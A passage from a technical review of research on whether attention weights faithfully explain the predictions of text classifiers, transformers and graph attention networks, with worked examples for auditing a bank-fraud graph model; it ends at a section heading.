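Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the words coloured by attention weight were responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on seven two-class tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge notes. They also used four question-answering tasks and one task about whether one sentence follows from another.

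Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that processes the passage forwards and backwards while keeping a running summary, so any word can influence any hidden state. For contrast, they used a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word independently of the words around it.

For the correlation test, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to each word while holding the attention weights fixed. They also deleted each word in turn and recorded how far the output moved. They then compared these rankings of the words with the attention ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation:

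$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With BiLSTM encoders, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. At 0.08, the two rankings put about 54% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With averaging encoders, the range was 0.48 to 0.84, but both extremes come from question-answering tasks, on which the averaging encoder was much less accurate. On the two-class tasks, where the encoders were about equally accurate, the averaging encoder's correlations were between 0.65 and 0.81. For one class of a task that separates baseball posts from hockey posts, switching from the BiLSTM to the averaging encoder raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.65. The deletion test showed a similar gap, about 0.375 on average.

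Jain and Wallace found that word-importance scores based on gradients and on deleting words agreed with each other better than attention weights agreed with either, by an average of 0.2 or more in rank correlation. They did not treat either kind of score as ground truth, and they accepted that unimportant words add noise to a rank correlation, but that noise should have affected every comparison equally.

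The substitution test changed the weights but kept the hidden states fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. Jain and Wallace then searched, for each passage, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many passages, the difference came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and a substitute set highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times.

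The main exception was discharge notes from patients with diabetes, where changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that are almost enough on their own to determine the diagnosis. Attention weights may therefore explain a decision better when it depends on one or two items than when the evidence is spread across many.

### Erasing the most attended items

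In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. In a trained classifier with five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the output layer.

Erasing the most attended item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and the exceptions mostly occurred when the two items had nearly equal attention weights. The difference in effect was often tiny, though, even when the weights differed by 0.4. Some models attended to sentences, usually ten or fewer, and in 84% to 90% of their test cases neither erasure changed the predicted class.

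Erasing only the top-ranked item may leave the class unchanged simply because several sentences carry the same evidence, so Serrano and Smith also erased items from the top of the ranking downwards until the class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Attention needed fewer than a random order, but often more than an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder used context, the gradient order changed the class first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Some of this advantage probably arises because gradients have a sign, which can put the items that support the current class first, while attention mixes them with items that oppose it. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

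### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the substitution test. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so the weights can't be treated as separate parts. Jain and Wallace had set new weights directly, separately for each passage, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an attention map may be an explanation without being the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so a search can adjust 179 weights while holding only one output steady, and it would be surprising if it found no alternative.

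Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for LSTM models on two-class tasks. The simplest trains the same model with attention fixed at equal weights and compares F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. Equal weights lowered F1 by 0.069 on the diabetes task (0.775 to 0.706) but by only 0.004 on AG News, a task that separates world news from business news. When the choice of weights contributes almost nothing to performance, a map of them can't explain much about the model's success. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped AG News and the other news task, baseball against hockey, which had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. An auditor can run the same equal-weights test on a graph attention network.

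In their second test, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

The third test took attention weights from a trained LSTM and froze them inside a simple model that sees each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help the simple model too. The fourth trained a complete adversarial model, $a$, to copy the predictions $\hat{y}_b$ of an ordinary model $b$ while moving its attention away, by minimising

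$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two models' class probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more distant attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the adversary's weights as guides for the simple model as well. The F1 scores were:

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb reviews |
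|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversarial LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

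On the diabetes task, the simple model reached 0.753 with the ordinary LSTM's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's. The ordinary LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, since the simple model did better with them than with weights it learned itself. But the diabetes comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the adversary was also a worse classifier (0.690 against 0.775). The comparison on IMDb film reviews avoids this problem, because the adversary classified as well as the ordinary model there, even though its attention had moved most of the way to the maximum distance from the ordinary model's (0.615 out of 0.69). The simple model still did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights.

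This result supports both sides. It shows that ordinary training tends to put attention on words that are informative about the label, while the adversary's weights do not. It also shows that a complete trained model can classify equally well with its attention on uninformative words, and someone reading its attention map could not tell this from its accuracy. A developer could exploit this. The frozen-weight test measures whether the weights identify useful words in the data, but not whether the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which is what an auditor assessing faithfulness wants to know.

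Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore refuted one argument but not much of the rest of the critique. Alternative weights found by hand for one passage do not show that the original weights were meaningless, and Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how easily attention weights can be changed. The weak correlations still hold, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that, for some tasks, models with very different attention can produce nearly the same output. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights. As late as 2024, Lopardo and colleagues judged that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

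### High attention on evidence against the prediction

The 2019 tests mostly asked how much an item mattered, without asking in which direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested the direction. For each input $x$ they took the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation score, removed it, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

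$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the item had supported the prediction. A violation occurred when the explanation gave an item a positive score but removing it made the model more confident. The researchers averaged over three ways of removing an item, so that one unnatural kind of input was less likely to decide the result. The models included recurrent and convolutional text classifiers as well as models that answer questions about images.

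Raw attention did badly. The share of violations was 0.31 on Yelp reviews, 0.28 on AG News and 0.40 on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. In two image questions out of five, then, the region with the most attention had been holding the model back from its answer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient nearly removed the problem, and Liu and colleagues took that product apart to see why:

| Score for each item | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
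|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Adding only the sign leaves the same item on top and corrects the direction in many cases. Adding only the size often puts a different item on top, which also helps, and on AG News it helps more than adding the sign. Attention's failures in this test therefore occur both because it cannot mark an item as counting against the class and because it often ranks the wrong item first.

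Testing attention weights for direction is fair, even if they were not meant to show it, because a compliance officer who sees a dark edge beside the word "flagged" will read the edge as a reason for the flag. Liu and colleagues also found that standard scores, including one for sufficiency, were nearly the same for explanations with and without violations, so an auditor could not rely on a good sufficiency score to confirm a map's direction. In the text models, violations became more common for almost every method as the number of layers grew, which may also matter for graph classifiers because they stack layers too.

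### Newer evidence from transformers

The text classifiers in the 2019 experiments were small and used attention once or twice. *Attention is not Explanation* did not test transformers, which use attention in every layer, with many heads, and are closer to graph attention networks in that respect.

Results for attention in language models vary widely with the setting. *ICE* (2026) scored attention and gradient explanations in seven language models by a win rate, where a score below 50% counts as misleading. In one set of results for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, attention scored 44.0% on long film reviews and 70.8% on news topics. For Llama 3.2, it scored 53.2% on short review sentences and 86.4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Of 56 English settings that removed words, 18 scored below 50%. Most of those involved gradients, which sometimes ranked function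 words at the start of a sentence above everything relevant to the task. *ICE* also found no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its agreement with human annotators, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat the two separately.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the raw attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which seem to help language models keep track of earlier text. They did this in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to those tokens rose by 16% to 24%. If the tokens help because models attend to them, the models should have made better use of context. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a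 net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse, though that result rests on only two runs.

By contrast, inserting a real comma at a clause boundary harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting a random word. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence is only suggestive, because they verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the added constant overrides weights that the model learned together with its other parts.

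In the same paper, Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact. Attention was about 92% lower at 80 tokens than at five in GPT-2, 90% lower in the smaller LLaMA model and 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the correct name above three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. Slower decay went with better retrieval, which weakens their argument, although three models of different designs can't establish much either way.

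The sharpest mismatch comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a family of equations, into two classes. The model takes a sequence of 128 numbers for each curve and classifies more than 99% of curves correctly. Konda used activation patching to find out which positions in the sequence matter. This method runs the model on a curve from each class, copies the internal vector at one position from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards that of the first.

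| Position in the sequence | Effect of patching | Attention in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The position with the most attention in this head, position 11, had hardly any effect. Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. The listed attention comes from a single head, so another head may have attended to position 31. The largest effect is also only 3.4% of the gap between the classes, so the evidence is spread over many positions. Konda found that the attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variation in the output, and that most of the variation came from a later part of the network that an attention map omits.

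The maps were informative at a coarser level. In 198 of 200 first-layer heads, across 50 trained models, prime-numbered positions got more attention than the rest. This makes mathematical sense because the values at prime positions determine all the others. Someone using the map would have been roughly right about what kind of input the model relies on but wrong about which position was decisive. Even the rough answer had exceptions, since three of the ten most influential positions were not prime. The error about the decisive position matters in an audit because a question about one flagged account depends on identifying the decisive input.

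Biologists sometimes read attention between genes as a network of which genes regulate which, which is close to reading edges off a graph. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) compared that reading with experiments that activate or repress genes. In a dataset where genes were activated, attention identified the effects with an area under the ROC curve of 0.55 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.65 for plain correlation between genes. In a second dataset, where genes were repressed, the two methods were indistinguishable, but there were only seven cases. The comparison tests attention against biology rather than against what the model used, but it is a reason not to treat a high weight between two items as the discovery of a relationship.

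### Mixing before attention

Much of the text evidence points to one cause, which Jain and Wallace suggested themselves. A BiLSTM mixes information between words before attention sees it, and the map then assigns each weight to a single word. The arithmetic shows why this matters. Let $x_t$ be the input vector of word $t$, $h_s$ the hidden state at position $s$ and $\theta$ the weights of the output layer. With the attention weights held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's gradients, the effect of word $t$ on the model's score $f$ is

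$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \sum_s \alpha_s \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\top}\theta$$

In an averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so the gradient has a single term, which is a multiple of $\alpha_t$. Part of the high correlation for these encoders therefore follows from their architecture. In a BiLSTM, every term can contribute to the gradient, and a word with almost no attention may have a large effect through the hidden states of other words.

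Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders fits this account. With a recurrent encoder, which mixes information across the whole passage, they often had to erase a large share of several hundred items before the predicted class changed. They had to erase far fewer with a convolutional encoder that reaches only two words to either side. Without any encoder they had to erase fewer still, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. They infer that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

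These comparisons swap one encoder for another, so other differences between the models could contribute. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, kept the LSTM and changed how similar its hidden states were. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\Big(h_i,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\Big)$$

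If all hidden states were identical, conicity would be 1 and every set of attention weights would give the same weighted sum. The hidden states of ordinary LSTMs had conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. Shuffling the attention weights of these LSTMs changed the output little on several datasets. Mohankumar and colleagues then added a penalty on conicity during training, which reduced conicity by 71% to 93% and left accuracy roughly comparable in most cases.

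The attention weights of the new models behaved much more like explanations. Shuffling them changed the output considerably, and in many tasks fewer of the most attended states had to be erased before the predicted class changed. The weights' correlation with gradients rose on most datasets, for instance from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on one sentence-pair task. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text but had received 28.6% of the attention, perhaps because its hidden states summarised the surrounding words. In the new models, its share of the attention fell to 3.1%.

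A BiLSTM tends to produce hidden states that are both similar and mixed, but these are different problems. When the states are similar, moving the attention hardly changes the prediction, whereas when they are mixed, the attention may affect the prediction a great deal but still point to the wrong word. The penalty acts directly only on similarity, so this experiment supports the argument from mixing less directly than it may seem to.

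Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defend attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, and their defence illustrates the second problem. They estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the kind of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, higher-ranked states consistently tended to carry more, except where the weights were nearly equal. This supports using attention to rank hidden states, on average over a test set, but doesn't show which words the information in those states came from.

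Message passing also mixes inputs, because each layer brings in features from nodes one step further away. The formula above applies to graphs with nodes in place of words. It suggests that the link between weights and inputs should be strong in the first layer of a graph attention network, which weights raw features as the averaging encoder does. The link should be weaker for attention pooling after several rounds of message passing, which is closer to the BiLSTM.

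In the network of five bank accounts, the second layer gives D's payment to A a weight of 0.55. With all attention weights held fixed, one more fraud report for D would raise A's second-layer value by only 0.04, while one more for E would raise it by 0.52. E never paid A, so the map of A's neighbourhood doesn't show E.

Graph classifiers differ from these text classifiers in ways that could make attention weights either more or less reliable as explanations. A BiLSTM can carry information across an entire passage, whereas two layers of message passing carry it only two steps, so mixing may be less of a problem in a sparse graph. A graph attention network also mixes information through attention weights that an auditor can read. In the five-account example, multiplying those weights along the path from E through D to A recovers the 0.52. However, trained models add learned matrices, nonlinear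 functions and several heads, any of which can make that calculation inaccurate. Repeated averaging also makes the vectors of connected nodes more similar, which could introduce the similarity problem as well.

None of these experiments involved a graph classifier, so extending their findings from words to nodes remains an inference. Graph experiments can test its prediction that an edge's attention weight agrees most with the effect of deleting that edge when attention is applied to raw features, and agrees less as more message passing comes before the attention. If trained graph attention networks showed no such decline, mixing would be a poor reason to extend the critique of text models to them.

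## Perturbation tests on trained graph attention networks

A perturbation test begins with a trained model and a score for every edge. The tester weakens one edge, reruns the model, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for the other edges. If the scores are faithful, the output should change most when the tester weakens the edges with the highest scores.

Applying a perturbation test to attention requires a single score for each edge, but a graph attention network computes a separate weight for every edge in every layer and head. Researchers usually take the mean of all those weights, called layer-averaged attention. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that the mean summarizes the weights poorly, and that researchers who used it as a baseline for their own explanation tools have underestimated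 how well attention explains predictions.

### From weights to an edge score

Their alternative, GAtt, follows the routes that information takes to the node whose label needs explaining. These routes form a computation tree with that target node at the root. The nodes that the last layer reads, including the target itself, are one level down, and the nodes that the previous layer reads are below those. An edge can appear in the tree several times. In a two-layer model of the five bank accounts, B's payment to A appears twice in A's tree because the second layer reads both B and A's own intermediate vector, which took in B's payment in the first layer. E's payment to D appears once, at the bottom.

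For each appearance, GAtt multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights between that edge and the root. It then adds up the results. In slightly simplified notation, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for target node $v$ in a model with $L$ layers is

$$\phi^{v}_{i\to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \alpha^{(m)}_{i\to j}\; P^{(m)}_{j\to v}$$

where $\alpha^{(m)}_{i\to j}$ is the edge's weight in layer $m$. To get $P^{(m)}_{j\to v}$, one multiplies the weights along each path from $j$ to $v$ through the later layers and sums over the paths. In the last layer no path remains, so $P$ is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise.

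Shin and colleagues give an example from a trained two-layer GAT. An edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that crosses the edge in the first layer must then pass through the target's link to itself, which has a second-layer weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, whereas the average of its weights across the two layers would be 0.575.

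The five accounts show how much the two scores can differ. With the same settings as before and two layers, A's value is 2.31, and the four payments compare as follows:

| Payment | Layer-averaged attention | GAtt score for A | Change in A's value after deleting the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.77 |
| D to A | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.63 |
| B to A | 0.42 | 0.31 | +0.13 |
| C to A | 0.16 | 0.12 | +0.12 |

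GAtt ranks the two payments on the path from E through D to A highest, as the deletions do, but in a different order. Layer averaging ranks B's payment above D's. It also gives E's payment to D a score of 0.74 whichever account an auditor asks about, even B, which that payment cannot reach. But GAtt leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply, so its score of 0.31 for B's payment doesn't show that deleting the payment would raise A's value.

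### Seven datasets and two kinds of attention

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on four citation networks, where the nodes are papers, and three small networks of university web pages. In each dataset they chose 100 target nodes at random and scored every edge that could affect them. They weakened an edge by setting its raw attention score to zero throughout the computation tree. They didn't delete the edge because a graph with a missing edge may be unlike anything in the training data.

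One of their measures was the drop in confidence, meaning the fall in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. They computed its Pearson correlation with the edge scores, which is 1 if the two rise in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The results for two-layer models with a single head were:

| Dataset | GAT: GAtt | GAT: layer average | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: layer average |
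|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

This result for GAT is much better than most of the results for text models. The attention weights predict the model's behaviour well when multiplied along paths, although the same weights look nearly uninformative when averaged over layers. Shin and colleagues conclude that graph attention networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation.

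The GATv2 results don't support such a broad conclusion. GAtt's correlation with the confidence drop on GATv2 ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 across the two depths tested. On Wisconsin with three layers, random scores correlated slightly better than GAtt (0.04 against 0.03). SuperGAT, another revision of GAT, gave correlations between 0.12 and 0.17 on Cora. Among the attention designs in the study, only the original GAT produced strong correlations.

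GAtt did better at predicting when weakening an edge would change the predicted label. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that an edge that changed the label scored higher than one that did not. For GATv2, it was between 0.90 and 1.00 on the citation networks and between 0.64 and 0.85 on the web pages. This is compatible with the weak correlations, since a score can identify the few edges that change the label without predicting how much the others matter.

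Some of the near-perfect figures may rest on very few cases, though. Random scores should average about 0.5, but for the two-layer GATv2 model on Pubmed they averaged 0.13. This suggests that hardly any edges changed a label there, which makes GAtt's 1.00 on the same model less impressive. The original GAT has a milder version of the same problem. On Arxiv its Pearson correlation was 0.78, but two rank correlations, which weight small effects as heavily as large ones, were only 0.20 and 0.26.

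Shin and colleagues think the two models differ because GAT uses a single ranking for all receiving nodes, which makes its weights more predictive of the output. If they are right, attention maps are more reliable in GAT, the model that can express less about the relationship between two particular nodes. An auditor can't assume that GAtt's good results apply to GATv2, the model Shahbazi and colleagues used in their money-laundering study.

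The comparison between depths also bears on the argument from mixing. Adding a third layer lowered the layer average's correlation in six of the seven GAT models, for example from 0.16 to 0.06 on Pubmed. GAtt's correlation rose in three and fell in four. Following the weights along paths therefore seems to recover much of what an extra layer obscures in GAT. However, two depths are weak evidence for a trend, and a third layer also brings in more distant edges, which a layer average cannot distinguish from near ones.

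Many practical models also use several attention heads. When Shin and colleagues averaged the weights over heads before applying GAtt, the correlation changed little in two-layer models. In three-layer models, going from one head to eight lowered it from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora, from 0.87 to 0.66 on Citeseer and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed.

The tests also covered whole-graph classification, using a three-layer GAT that sums its node vectors. Each edge's score was the sum of its GAtt scores over all target nodes. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, GAtt predicted label changes with an area under the curve of 0.87, against 0.47 for layer averaging and 0.49 for random scores. On a set of hospital contact networks, the results were much closer, at 0.60 for GAtt, 0.57 for layer averaging and 0.49 for random scores. The evidence for graph-level decisions is therefore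 weaker than for node-level ones, and it covers only GAT.

### How much the learned weights add

GAtt beats layer averaging partly because it accounts for distance. Suppose every neighbourhood has four members and the model has learned nothing, so every weight is 0.25. In a two-layer model, GAtt gives an edge into the target a score of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.31, and gives an edge one step further away about 0.06. Layer averaging gives both edges 0.25. Near edges usually affect a node more than distant ones, so even in this model GAtt would probably correlate with the confidence drop, while layer averaging would not.

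Shin and colleagues also tested a variant of GAtt that supports the same conclusion. It adds up an edge's weights over its appearances in the tree but doesn't multiply them along paths. On Cora with two layers, the variant reached 0.77, compared with 0.18 for the layer average and 0.85 for full GAtt. Multiplying weights along paths mattered more with three layers, where the variant reached 0.42 on Pubmed and GAtt reached 0.85.

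The tests lack a baseline that uses GAtt's formula with equal weights in place of the learned ones. If this baseline scored nearly as well as GAtt, the explanation would mostly describe the shape of the graph, which an auditor can see without the model. An auditor who uses GAtt should run this comparison, since it takes little extra work. GAtt took about 15 minutes for 10,000 target nodes on Arxiv, whereas PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to pick out edges, took almost 15 hours.

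Several researchers have found that trained graph attention is nearly uniform, which gives some reason to expect a close result. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that GAT's weights were almost uniform within most neighbourhoods, especially small ones, and often in large ones. *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023) finds that the weights of both GAT and GATv2 were very close to those of plain averaging in two-layer models.

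The equal-weights test that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran on text models has a close counterpart for graphs. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, studied graphs with several kinds of nodes and relations, such as authors, papers and subjects. Models for such graphs can use neighbour attention among nodes connected by the same relation, and a second kind of attention that weighs the relations against each other. The researchers removed each kind in turn from two models, HAN and HGB, and averaged 20 runs. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

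| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Equal weights within each relation | Equal weights for the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, DBLP | 93.06 | 93.23 | 92.66 |
| HAN, ACM | 90.15 | 90.48 | 89.67 |
| HGB, DBLP | 94.53 | 94.58 | 94.15 |
| HGB, ACM | 93.03 | 93.05 | 92.27 |

Giving equal weights to all neighbours within a relation never lowered the score. Trained HGB models already gave these neighbours similar weights, so the change altered little. Giving equal weights to the relations themselves lowered the score every time, but by less than one percentage point. A map of how much weight the model gave each relation might therefore be useful in an audit of a fraud model that combines transfers with shared addresses, even if a map of the weights on individual neighbours is not.

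Some models do depend on unequal attention weights. *GTIN* (2026) describes a model that predicts events in graphs that change over time. Replacing its attention with a plain mean lowered performance, most clearly for nodes in dense or varied parts of the graph. Auditors therefore need to run the equal-weights test on each model they audit. If equalising the weights lowers performance, the weights are useful to the model, but the highest weight could still fall on a neighbour that didn't decide a particular case.

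### What counts as weakening an edge

Setting a raw score to zero can raise an edge's attention weight instead of lowering it, as in the following example, which is not from Shin and colleagues. Suppose a node has four neighbours and three of them have raw scores of 0. If the fourth has a score of 2, setting it to zero lowers its attention weight from 0.71 to 0.25. If the fourth has a score of −2, setting it to zero raises its weight from 0.04 to 0.25. In the second case, the test measures the effect of adding weight to an edge that originally had almost none.

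The overall level of the raw scores also affects the test result, although it has no effect on the model's predictions. Four neighbours with raw scores of 5 each get a weight of 0.25, and so do four neighbours with raw scores of −5. Setting one score to zero cuts that neighbour's weight to 0.002 in the first case, which is close to deleting it, but raises it to 0.98 in the second. Two models with identical attention maps and predictions could therefore get very different results on this test.

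GAT's formula applies LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative scores towards zero. GATv2's formula does not, so the problem could affect GATv2 more. It is unknown whether the problem contributed to the weak GATv2 correlations, but recording the raw scores or repeating the test with a different way of weakening edges could show whether it did.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two interventions that researchers often treat as one. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the model recomputes the attention weights of the remaining edges. Message suppression keeps the edge and leaves all attention weights unchanged, but sets the message along that edge to zero.

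C's payment in the one-layer model of the five accounts shows how much depends on the choice. A's original value is 1.45, and there are now four ways to take C's influence away:

| Change | A's new value |
|---|---|
| Suppress the message from C | 1.22 |
| Set C's fraud reports to zero | 1.42 |
| Set the raw score of C's payment to zero | 1.52 |
| Delete C's payment | 1.57 |

The gap of 0.35 between suppression and deletion comes entirely from the other payments. For a layer that sums its messages, Di Mauro and colleagues show that the difference at a node $v$ between deleting and suppressing a set of edges $U$ is

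$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \,\notin\, U} \left(\alpha'_{uv} - \alpha_{uv}\right)\psi_u$$

where the sum covers the neighbours that keep their edges, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are their weights before and after the deletion, and $\psi_u$ is the message from neighbour $u$. The formula applies to the first layer, and later layers can amplify the gap or cancel it.

They then tested whether the choice between the two interventions matters in trained graph classifiers. For each intervention, they ranked the edges using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as an edge goes gradually from absent to present. They scored both rankings under both interventions by removing up to half of the edges, highest-ranked first, and measuring how far the model's score for its predicted class fell. The experiment covered nine datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and model type.

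The GIN model adds up messages without weights that depend on the other edges, so the two interventions should agree exactly, and they agreed to within 0.00001. The researchers could report 11 combinations for GATv2 and for GCN, which weights messages by the number of neighbours. In 10 of them, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on the intervention used for scoring. In nine, each ranking scored better under the intervention that had produced it.

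The experiment didn't rank edges by attention, so it provides no direct evidence about attention maps. But it does mean that a high fidelity score for any explanation of a GATv2 model depends partly on which intervention the test uses. Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either intervention the correct one. A compliance officer would use deletion to find out whether A would have been flagged if C had never paid, and suppression to find out how much C's payment contributed to the value that A actually received. An audit report should state which intervention was used, and ideally give results for both.

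### Stability when the graph changes

The tests described so far weakened existing edges. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead attached extra edges and neighbouring nodes to a few selected nodes and measured how much the attention weights and predictions changed. The graph used by a fraud model changes in a similar way whenever an account receives a few small payments, which a launderer could arrange on purpose.

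The models' performance often dropped sharply. On a network of products from Amazon's photo department, GAT's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24 and GATv2's from 0.80 to 0.37, while a graph transformer's fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. The attention weights also changed, and in some of the illustrated cases, different neighbours received the highest weights.

Hu and colleagues removed edges in order of attention and counted how many correctly classified nodes remained correctly classified. On the clean graphs, removing the most attended edges caused more errors than removing the least attended ones, so the weights carried some information about edge importance. After a mild attack on the graph, removing the least attended edges raised accuracy for GAT and GATv2, which the researchers call a complete loss of interpretability.

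That conclusion is too strong. GAT's predictions changed so much that the reasons for them probably changed too, and a faithful attention map should show that change. Instability is a serious defect in a fraud model, but a map of an unstable model can be unstable and still accurate. The rise in accuracy is also ambiguous, because removing the lowest-ranked edges may have removed some of the injected ones and so undone part of their effect.

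Their remedy, FGAI, trains a replacement for the attention weights with four aims. The replacement should keep the same top neighbours as the original attention, keep them when noise is added to the weights, give nearly the same predictions as the original model, and keep those predictions under noise. The first aim relies on an overlap measure,

$$V_k(w, \tilde{w}) = \frac{1}{k}\,\left|\,T_k(w) \cap T_k(\tilde{w})\,\right|$$

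where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ neighbours with the largest weights. With FGAI, GAT's F1 score on the Amazon photo network was 0.87 before the perturbation and 0.86 after it, and the attention weights moved about a fifth as far as before.

FGAI clearly made the models more robust. It is less certain that it made attention more faithful, because its first aim is to preserve the original attention map, without testing whether that map was right. Stability is also easy to achieve without good predictions. A GAT with layer normalisation, one of the comparison methods, had an F1 score of 0.07 on a large citation network both before and after the perturbation. FGAI's replacement weights explain only a model that uses them, so an auditor could not use a stable map from FGAI to explain the original GAT.

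### Training attention to be concentrated

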